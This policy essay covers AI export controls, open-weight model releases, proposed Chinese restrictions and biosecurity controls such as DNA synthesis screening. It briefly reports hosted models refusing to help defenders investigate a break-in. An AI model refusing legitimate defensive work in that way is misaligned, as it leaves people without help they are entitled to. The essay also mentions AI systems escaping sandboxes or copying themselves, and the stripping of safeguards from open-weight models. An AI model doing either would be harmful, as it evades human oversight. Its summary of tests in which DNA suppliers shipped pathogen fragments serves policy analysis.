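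Megaspeed rents computing power to Alibaba, which lent it money in June 2024 and remains its largest customer, according to a Financial Times report relayed in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Washington tolerated such rentals at the time, as ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026) explains. Under the November rule, Megaspeed would need a license to provide Alibaba with more computing power than the threshold. If Alibaba used more than half of a data center's capacity, even the earlier arrangement would violate the 2023 rule under BIS's disputed reading. Inspectors can confirm by counting the chips that they are still in Malaysia, but they have to examine customer records to find out who uses them.

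Enforcement also depends on the Commerce Department, which did not write the rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it, which the law firm WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. According to Outlook India, the New York Times alleged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had tried to weaken restrictions on chip sales to China.

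### Allies, rival chips and cheaper training

The controls burden companies in friendly countries. A Malaysian data center company now needs a license for chips that an American competitor nearby can import without one. The rule also affects foreign chip designers by tightening checks on factories that make advanced chips for others. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for designers in Israel unless BIS has already approved them. Industry and allies protested the AI Diffusion Rule before the government decided in 2025 not to enforce it.

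The new rule is narrower than the old one, which would have required licenses worldwide. Katten expects data centers in places such as Europe to keep buying American chips for ordinary customers. Malaysia has shown some sign of cooperation. Its trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. These threats may secure cooperation for now, but they give those countries a reason to look for other suppliers.

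Export controls give China a stronger reason to replace American chips and may speed up its efforts. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the October 2023 controls as a bet that American innovation would stay ahead of this substitution. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that Washington repeatedly underestimated Chinese workarounds. In September 2023, Huawei sold a phone with a Chinese-made processor much more advanced than the controls were meant to let China's chipmakers produce. Developers can also combine many weaker chips, though this is less efficient.

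Defenders of the controls reply that Huawei is still far behind. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes generous assumptions about Huawei's output and finds that it would produce only 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI likewise estimates less than 4% for 2026. These percentages are good evidence that China cannot soon match American supply, but weaker evidence that it cannot train dangerous models, because Huawei's output can grow even while it shrinks relative to Nvidia's. In CFR's scenario, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025 and four million in 2027.

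American policy on rival chips is also inconsistent. Selling China up to a million H200-class chips might reduce demand for Huawei's products. But an H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100, so those sales could supply about 1,300 times the computing power that a Chinese company is allowed to rent from one data center abroad without a license.

Any fixed threshold gradually weakens as better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. If methods for training language models have improved at the rates Pilz and colleagues cite for image classifiers, three years of progress would cut the time needed to match GPT-4 on 750 H100s from about two years to between seven weeks and five months. BIS would have to lower the threshold repeatedly to keep blocking the same capability.

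The controls can still slow developers who want to keep up with the leaders, because the leaders benefit from better methods too. If a Chinese laboratory rented a quarter of its computing power abroad and lost it all, better methods would take about four to six and a half months to make up for the loss at the same rates. The delay would be shorter if the laboratory replaced some of the capacity with smuggled, Chinese-made or licensed chips. But several measured lags are only about four months, so even half the full delay would noticeably lengthen the time for which a leading laboratory's security keeps a new capability from others.

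## Controls on published weights and on developers abroad

Limits on chips mainly slow developers who want to train new models, and do little to stop someone who downloads a finished one. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, controls on who can acquire that model no longer work, because nobody can recall the copies. People who hold copies can also remove the model's safeguards.

Copying is also quick. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. At one byte each, they make a 2.8-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Downloading it at one gigabit a second would take a little over six hours. If 1,000 people downloaded it before a court ordered them all to delete it, and each had an independent 99% chance of obeying, the chance that no copy survived would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.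 One surviving copy would be enough to restart distribution.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on June 13, 2026, one day after the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026). The model's license lets anyone use, change and sell it. CAISI judged it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports.

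Tech Times concluded from two security evaluations that GLM-5.2 matched or approached leading American models at the type of work that had worried Washington. CAISI was more cautious, estimating that it lagged by about four months in cyber capabilities. The directive still denied foreigners two newer models, so it would be too strong to say it failed, but it could not deny them capabilities that GLM-5.2 already had.

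Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. The model scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, three points behind the best closed American model and six ahead of GLM-5.2, according to Rogin and Frankel in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. Moonshot could ban users or tighten filters until July 27, when it published the weights and gave up that control.

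Kimi K3 could occasionally complete the kind of simulated network attack that had distinguished Mythos Preview from other models in April. Within four months of the Mythos announcement, anyone with suitable machines could run a model with some of this ability without stealing from Anthropic. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily. Anthropic's restriction still kept outsiders from using a much more reliable tool for network attacks, but they could now get some of the capability elsewhere.

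### Where a rule could act

| Point of control | What a rule could require | Who could still get the model |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Tests, a delay, release in tiers, a license | Anyone, if a developer outside the rule's reach publishes an equivalent |
| Sites that host the files | Removal, or identity checks before a download | Anyone who finds a copy elsewhere |
| Companies that run the model for customers | Customer checks, filters, bans | Anyone who runs it privately |
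| Chips and rented computing | Limits on large purchases and rentals | Anyone who needs only a few machines |

Only rules that apply before publication can keep a model's weights out of circulation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, in which a developer opens a model only as far as a rigorous risk assessment supports. For example, a developer might publish a small model for everyone, give a larger one to vetted researchers and keep the largest on its own servers. The assessment has to cover the model with its refusals removed and after further training, because some users will make both changes.

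Delaying publication can help even if the developer eventually publishes the model. In the earlier illustration with a four-month lag, a three-month delay raises the defenders' chance of finishing first from 45% to 60% with weak laboratory security, and from 48% to 68% with strong security. The delay thus increases the benefit of strong security from 3 to 8 percentage points. But if another developer plans to publish an equivalent model one month after the original date, the lag grows only to five months, and the chance with weak security rises only to 51%.

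Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a file within minutes or require users to identify themselves before downloading it. This deters casual users, but anyone who downloaded the file before it was removed can upload it to a site in another country.

Companies that run open-weight models for others have more control, because they can screen requests and ban customers, much as the developer of a closed model does. They include Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI, and a user without dozens of linked chips may need such a company to run the largest models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that these firms are often better placed than developers to act against misuse. But they compete mostly on price, and a firm that blocks questionable requests may lose customers to one that does not. A rule would have to cover all of these firms,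 and it would still miss people who run the models privately.

### Legal limits on controlling weights

American export law does not cover technology that is already public. The January 2025 rule on model weights applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but excluded those that counted as "published" (WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, 2025). In effect, a developer needed a license to send the weights of such a model to a foreign company but not to post them publicly.

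Publication also loosened the rule for closed models. According to the National Law Review, the rule did not cover any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight model, so the threshold would rise with each larger release. An adapted open-weight model was covered only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. The earlier example of fine-tuning took 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of that minimum. The government abandoned the license requirement for weights in May 2025, but the exclusion for published technology remains because it is part of the general export regulations.

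Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published on the legal site Lawfare, that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints after a model's weights are released. A staff summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle* names two of them, services that help users customize a model and the supply of computing power. Controls on the weights themselves face legal and practical obstacles. Khawam expects open-weight models to remain widely available whatever the US government does, and urges it to learn what its tools can do before another crisis forces it to improvise.

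Restricting customization is sensible because a published model may need further training before it is good at a particular attack. An export rule could stop an American company from doing that training for a foreign military contractor. It would have less effect on a skilled group, which can rent chips below the licensing threshold and train the model itself. Just Security points out that export controls also don't address domestic misuse. It adds that requiring checks on every foreign user would destroy the open access that makes these models useful, and it favors judging models one by one.

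A domestic licensing law would avoid the limits of export law but might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. A developer could say that publishing weights communicates research to people who study and build on it. The government could reply that nobody reads trillions of numbers and that the file's purpose is to make a machine work.

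American courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and proof from the censor that the restriction was justified. A license for weights could follow the same pattern by setting a fixed deadline for the tests and requiring the agency to show a specific danger. Vagle's advice is practical because a law with such protections is more likely to survive if the courts later decide that weights are speech. But evaluators might have to prove a danger within weeks, and testing a model's full abilities can take longer.

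### The case for open weights

Publishing a model's weights lowers its price because any company with servers can then offer it, and competition pushes the price toward the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes. Townhall's *America Won't Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026), an opinion column, cites Georgia Tech research that found open models cost about $0.23 per million tokens and closed models about $1.86. At those prices, a company that processes ten billion tokens a month would pay $2,300 for open models instead of $18,600 for closed ones. The same research found that open models start at about 90% of closed models' performance and catch up in about 13 weeks.

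Researchers also benefit, because they can test a published model without the developer's permission. The developer of a hosted model could refuse them access or change the model halfway through a study.

Owning a copy also protects users from decisions that governments and courts make about the supplier. When Fable was unavailable for three weeks, foreign customers saw how suddenly a government can cut them off. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identities removed, to news organizations suing it for copyright infringement. The Atlantic Council uses this case to argue for models that customers run on their own hardware, where no outside supplier stores their conversations.

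Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a leading model. If the United States shut down its open development, many of them would probably build on Chinese models instead, according to Just Security. Many already do. According to the National Law Review, Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads and underlie about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face.

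Users who adopt China's open models to avoid depending on the United States can end up depending on China. Lawfare compares these models with the subsidized telecom equipment that Chinese firms sold to poorer countries, where replacing a supplier later took years. The comparison is only partly fair, because a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer stops cooperating. But users would lose access to future versions, which is a serious loss when models improve every few months.

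Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after hosted models refused to help. Vetted access to a closed model might have solved the refusals, but it would not have let the staff keep the sensitive records on their own machines. One incident is too little evidence to tell how often defenders need open weights, but it does show that a rule against every model with cyber skills would hurt people who repair the damage from attacks.

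Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) says that open-weight systems are "not inherently less secure" than closed ones. That is a reasonable claim about a customer's data, which may be safer on the customer's own computers. It is much harder to defend for misuse, because a published model's safeguards stay in place only if whoever downloads it chooses to keep them.

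### The industry letter and Anthropic's position

On July 24, 2026, American companies published a letter defending open models, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, and the industry campaign was a response. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* reports that nearly 150 companies signed the letter, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. The signatories opposed new restrictions and defended distillation as ordinary practice. They warned that blanket restrictions would weaken competition and leave critical technology with a few providers.

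The letter begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose approach produced software that now supports most of the internet and many American military systems. This is a good precedent for the economic benefits but a weaker one for safety. Users of open-source software want the corrected version when programmers fix a flaw, but an attacker has good reason to keep using the old model when a developer releases one with better safeguards.

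The signatories also had commercial motives. Nvidia sells more chips if many companies run their own models, and Meta's open models undercut rivals without hurting its advertising business. OpenAI has accused Chinese firms of the same distillation that the letter defends. The letter's arguments could still be sound, but the number of signatures is weak evidence for them because of these motives.

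Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei rejected a ban on open models in a separate post. Mishcon de Reya (2026), a British law firm, summarizes Anthropic's proposals as tighter export controls on chips, action against large-scale copying of models, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models. Anthropic supports open models where the risks are limited.

Anthropic (2026) considers it irrelevant whether a model has open weights when the danger is that an authoritarian government will use AI for war or repression. It reasons that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army. This is persuasive for armies, which have their own developers, but a ransomware gang has none, so its access to a model depends on whether the weights are published. The chip controls that Anthropic favors are aimed at the danger from armies, while tests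 before release are aimed at the danger from gangs.

Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible but warns that restrictions may favor large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers. The Hindustan Times editorial similarly complains that chip controls, mandatory tests and a crackdown on distillation all help those who already own the computing power. Requiring tests only for the most powerful models would answer part of this objection, because a university that adapts a small model would pay nothing, while Moonshot and Anthropic would bear similar costs. The law would still need a way to make Moonshot comply.

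Tech Policy Press agrees with the signatories that banning open models is a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk. This is the most defensible position in the debate, since a test measures what the model can do and applies equally to open and closed developers. The standards would still have to differ, because an open model would have to be safe enough without the classifiers that could let a closed model pass.

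American laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it if they publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators approve them. These models would have to be capable enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to release, and the Institute admits that the range of capability that meets both conditions may be narrow. If an equally capable Chinese model is already free to download, the American release gives attackers little they do not already have. This argument fails if the schedule pushes laboratories to publish a more capable model than any already available.

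### Beijing's proposed limits

American licensing cannot stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing a model in China. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the US government seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to its export blacklist, and Rogin and Frankel report that it was considering limits on American firms' access to Chinese open models. Both measures could reduce those developers' income and American dependence on them, but neither would stop criminals from obtaining published weights.

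The Chinese government can act before a model's weights are published. On July 7, Reuters reported that it was considering export controls on Chinese models, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). The Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and its options extended to barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). On July 17, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that the world should seize a "historic opportunity" for open source.

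These positions are compatible if the rules depend on how capable a model is. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect China to release basic models freely, review leading ones and keep the most sensitive within the country. They see open weights as a response to China's shortage of computing power and to the lack of American legal tools against published models.

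A draft followed on October 16, listing 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Companies must register exports of any listed technology while the government considers comments. The table draws on ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) and Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*.

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Exempt |
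| Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, at least 10²⁶ training operations, or a place in the world's top ten | License |
| Systems that find and exploit flaws in software | License |
| Systems with high success at running malicious code, evading defenses, escaping sandboxes or copying themselves | Export ban |
| Models trained on data whose leak could seriously threaten the state or economy | Export ban |

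Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold, but its weights are already public. The training threshold would currently cover no models, since the largest released Chinese ones took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. As of October, none of Z.ai's models had two trillion parameters either. The ban on strong cyber systems could matter more for a successor to GLM-5.3, the model that could attack browsers. If officials applied the ban strictly, it could delay the next such capability, which security at American laboratories cannot do.

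The rule's effect depends largely on how officials treat open releases. The ministry plans simplified procedures for them, such as automatic licensing, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Colville asks whether this will be extra paperwork or a new means of control. Automatic approval within a few days would barely lengthen the lag. ChinaTalk adds that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rule is final, and could later design models with just under two trillion parameters.

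The ministry's spokesperson justified the draft partly by citing the danger that non-state groups could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on leading models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is showing it could stop the supply without actually stopping it. CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, describes the draft as a signal of a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open models. That caution is appropriate, because very little would change if the government approved every open release.

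### What an agreement would have to verify

Neither the United States nor China gains much from holding back its models if the other publishes equivalents. Axios reported that on September 25, 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Beijing calls the dialogue the China-US AI Dialogue. The countries could use the channel to warn each other when test agents escape, and negotiators could discuss limits in the dialogue, but neither arrangement restricts what anyone may publish. The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, a separate body that 29 countries founded in July, is part of a Chinese policy of spreading AI more widely.

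Adler's "mutual containment" and the worldwide halt that Barnett and Scher want governments to prepare would need much more. The usual model for such an agreement is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. In an AI version, the leading countries might keep dangerous models unpublished and guarantee everyone else hosted access to safer ones. Macron's complaint about the off switch suggests that other countries would want protection against suddenly losing that access.

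| Promise | What inspectors would have to examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No publication of dangerous weights | Public sites and any model that appears there | Detection comes too late |
| Tests before release | The unreleased model without its safeguards | The developer could present a weaker version |
| Strong security for weights | Servers, staff access and records | A rival's inspectors would learn secrets and weak points |
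| No secret training of dangerous models | Chip records and large data centers | Adapting an existing model needs few chips |
| No dangerous access for outsiders | Customer and reseller records | Front companies and customers' privacy |

Large training runs are the easiest to check. At the speed and 40% utilization assumed for rented chips, training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, which draw roughly 43 megawatts. Inspectors could find such a site from its power supply and then compare its chips with sales records. The nuclear comparison works fairly well here because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few expensive facilities.

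The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails once a model has been trained. Nuclear inspectors measure a country's uranium and compare the result with its records, and they treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. Stealing uranium reduces the stock they measure, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

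The computation needed for a given AI capability also falls faster. At the rates of improvement given in the section on lags, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take between 1.6 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ two years later. The number of chips needed would fall from 32,000 to between 5,000 and 11,000. The agreement would have to lower its threshold each year, and a growing number of companies with ordinary uses for the chips would oppose this.

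Peaceful access is also harder to separate from the dangerous technology in AI than in nuclear power. Customers can train another model on the answers they buy, whereas a country that buys electricity from a neighbor's reactor gets no uranium. An AI agreement that guaranteed hosted access would therefore need rules against this kind of training, called distillation, and inspectors who could trace resellers.

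A violation would also spread the technology further than a breach of the nuclear treaty would, because a developer that publishes one dangerous model gives it to everyone with enough hardware. Sanctions might deter the next developer but could not restore control over that model. Inspectors would therefore have to learn of a planned release in advance, which requires access to models that companies and governments still keep secret.

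## Controls on what an attacker needs besides the model

Even after a dangerous model is free to download, governments can control some of the other things an attacker needs. Sytsma, whose framework explains how falling costs weaken controls on AI, expects these inputs to matter more than the models in the long run. Biology offers the best test of that claim. A model can only give advice, and someone who wants to start an outbreak also needs a pathogen, the skill to handle it and a place to work.

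### Biosafety, possession and purchase

Biosafety levels, numbered one to four, set out how laboratories should work with microbes. At level one, staff handle harmless organisms on an open bench, while at level four they wear sealed suits or use sealed cabinets to handle viruses such as Ebola. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the US government's biosafety manual advises laboratories to treat DNA that can produce an infectious virus as carefully as the virus itself. The levels protect staff and neighbors from accidents, but they do not determine who may have the virus.

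The Federal Select Agent Program controls possession of pathogens and toxins that the US government lists as severe threats. An institution that wants to hold one has to register, show that its facilities are suitable, have its staff screened and keep a strict inventory. The rules also apply to transfers, and they treat the complete genomes of some viruses as select agents. A separate 2004 law sets a sentence of 25 years to life in prison for anyone who acquires or makes the smallpox virus without permission.

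DNA synthesis screening controls purchases of custom DNA, which researchers routinely order from companies that build it to a sequence the customer sends. *Screening State of Play*, which draws on 18 interviews with suppliers and other people in the field, describes the usual procedure. The supplier checks that the customer belongs to an organization with a legitimate use for DNA, and software compares the order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, an employee reviews the order and may ask the customer to justify it.

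| Control | What it governs | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | How a laboratory works | Sandboxes for test agents |
| Select Agent Program | Who may possess a listed pathogen | A license to hold a model's weights |
| DNA synthesis screening | Who may buy the parts | Checks on buyers of chips and computing power |

### The horsepox synthesis

In 2018 a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta reported that it had synthesized horsepox virus using DNA from a commercial supplier, without needing a sample of the virus. The team hoped to develop a better vaccine. Horsepox is not considered a serious danger to people, but IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes it as a close relative of smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people before vaccination eradicated it.

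Officially, smallpox virus survives in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Guarding those stocks was long the main protection against the disease's return. The horsepox work suggested that a skilled team might one day make smallpox without access to either stock. A year earlier, DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall (2017) had warned in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* that DNA synthesis could let someone make certain pathogens from sequences on the internet, without obtaining a sample. Scientists had already shown this was possible with poliovirus in 2002. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, called that work a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing."

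Good security can protect both the two smallpox stocks and an AI laboratory's weights from theft, but it doesn't stop someone who can make an equivalent. Smallpox is still much harder to produce independently than many AI models. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, consider smallpox extraordinarily difficult to obtain by synthesis, so guarding the stocks still keeps the virus from almost everyone.

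### Tests of DNA suppliers

Journalists and researchers have tested suppliers by placing suspicious orders. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a piece of the smallpox genome to a house in London under an invented company name. The piece was less than a thousandth of the genome and harmless by itself. In a more recent informal test, a supplier sent a short fragment of the Ebola genome to a shared office and asked no questions, according to IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*.

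Edison and colleagues ran a much larger test, with the knowledge of law enforcement. They ordered DNA fragments from the 1918 influenza virus or the toxin ricin from 38 suppliers. The buyer used a pseudonym, had no publications in molecular biology and gave the address of a nonprofit without a laboratory. Thirty-six suppliers shipped fragments. Only one asked for evidence of authorization, and it asked about ricin but sent influenza fragments without comment. Some weeks later, after the police were supposed to have spoken to the suppliers, the team placed more obvious orders with eight American firms, which all shipped without checking who the buyer was.

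Weak rules explain the results at least as much as weak software does. Every fragment was legal to sell, and no supplier could see what the buyer had ordered from the others. Several members of the industry's main screening group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, told the team that they had recognized the sequences. They shipped them anyway because the individual pieces were harmless and customers would go elsewhere if such orders were delayed. AI companies face similar pressure when a competitor has weaker safeguards.

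The test is limited evidence about suppliers today. Edison and colleagues designed it around US guidance from 2010, which the government has since replaced. They did not test Chinese suppliers, which have an estimated 40% of the world market. Even with the DNA, a buyer would need considerable skill to produce a working virus.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

| Place | Duty to screen DNA orders | Proposals |
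|---|---|---|
| United States | A condition of federal life-science funding, in full force from October 2027 | Two bills in Congress and one in California |
| European Union | Apparently none for the whole EU, though France regulates some fragments | Several options for a common rule |
| United Kingdom | Apparently none, only voluntary guidance | Work toward stronger rules |

The US government announced its current DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. They must check their customers, screen all but the shortest orders with software verified by the standards agency NIST, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers with trial attacks.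 An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older machines remain in use, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The government encourages manufacturers to buy those machines back but does not require it.

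Private companies and individuals who take no federal research money can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* explains that even such a supplier may not sell regulated sequences to unauthorized buyers, so it must at least check for those. The Edison test shows that this requirement does little to prevent the sale of fragments outside the regulations.

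Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the duty to suppliers regardless of who their customers are. The Senate bill would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Neither bill had become law when NTI wrote on November 12, and NTI hoped for a combined version early in the next Congress.

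Many suppliers want a law that makes screening mandatory. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, calls the current system largely "an honor system" that rewards firms for skipping checks. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in a June 2026 open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*.

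France shows that a legal duty can change what suppliers do. Its rules on certain longer fragments from listed pathogens carry criminal penalties. Edison and colleagues report that suppliers serving French researchers adopted screening tools much more widely after the government drew attention to the rules in 2024. Some of these suppliers had earlier declined to use free tools. Elsewhere in Europe, the law appears to have lagged behind. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes EU and British work on screening as parallel to the American initiative. Hopkins expects American rules to spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will have to screen to sell in the US.

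A RAND study of three possible EU policies assumes that determined buyers will try repeatedly and that some will turn to suppliers outside the EU. Repeated attempts make reporting blocked orders to police as important as screening. As an illustration, if each dangerous order has a 20% chance of getting through, a buyer who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If half of all blocked orders lead police to the buyer, each order has a 20% chance of success, a 40% chance of ending in arrest and a 40% chance of leading to another try. The buyer's chance of ever succeeding is then at most 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one in three, however many times they try.

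### A trial of what novices can do with AI

Besides material, the other main obstacle for an attacker is skill. By the summer of 2025, AI models were outperforming experts on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The largest public experiment on skill took place that summer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models could make beginners competent in a real laboratory.

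Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Seventy-six could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and their only training was in safety and how to use AI models.

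Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the rate with AI could plausibly be from about 1.6% to 17%. The trial provides no evidence that AI helped people complete all three tasks, but it cannot rule out that AI doubled the completion rate.

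The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the low rates they saw, they calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, claims only some confidence that there was no large effect.

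Other results suggest that AI gave a modest advantage. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

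Skill was a serious barrier. Of the 153 participants, 144 failed to complete the core sequence even though they were given a laboratory, equipment and supplies. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos demonstrate manual techniques. But a later analysis of participants' conversations by RAND and the research group SecureBio found that the models also often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Better models could remove the part of the barrier caused by wrong advice, even if users had no more practical skill.

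The trial ended in August 2025, before the release of several generations of more capable models, so its results should not reassure anyone about those models. It also did not measure how well controls on materials work, because Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which a real attacker would have to do. The attacker might also be a trained biologist, for whom skill would be less of an obstacle and access to materials might matter more.

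### Repairing software during the lag

Cyberattacks need no scarce material. An attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and a flaw in the target's defenses, and a capable model can help find the flaw. Defenders can fix the flaw before attackers get a comparable model.

There is much less public evidence on fixes than on discoveries. Anthropic's count of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing does not show how many of them software makers have fixed, how quickly, or how many users have installed the fixes.

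A simple calculation shows why these figures matter. Suppose that software makers take two months on average to fix a flaw, and that users take another month on average to install the fix. If both times vary randomly around their averages (technically, if they are exponentially distributed), the share of flaws still open on a typical user's machine after t months is

2e^(−t/2) − e^(−t)

After four months, 25% are still open, or about 2,500 out of 10,000. The table applies the same reasoning to faster and slower repairs.

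| Average time to fix, then to install | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month, then half a month | 3.6% | 0.07% |
| 2 months, then 1 month | 25% | 3.6% |
| 6 months, then 3 months | 76% | 46% |

Halving both repair times reduces exposure by the same amount as doubling the lag. A software maker can speed up its own repairs, but a longer lag depends on competitors and foreign governments. The calculation is probably optimistic, because some hospital devices and factory controllers never receive updates. An attacker also often needs only one flaw, and may find one that the defenders missed.

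Publishing a fix creates a risk, because attackers can learn from it before users install it, as GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks showed. Automatic updates shorten that period. If AI finds flaws faster than programmers can test and distribute fixes, software makers will have to decide which flaws to fix first. Giving more defenders access to the restricted model will not solve that problem by itself.

### How long these controls can last

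Controls on materials have an important advantage over controls on models because copying a model costs almost nothing, while every attacker who wants a biological weapon needs a separate supply of material and somewhere to work. DNA screening also applies whichever model the buyer used, including a stolen one or one that a developer published years ago. Screening can also help offset better AI advice. In a hypothetical example, an attacker has a 5% chance of mastering the procedure and a 95% chance of obtaining the DNA, for a combined chance of 4.75%. If AI doubles the chance of mastering the procedure to 10% but screening cuts the chance of obtaining the DNA to 20%, the combined chance falls to 2%.

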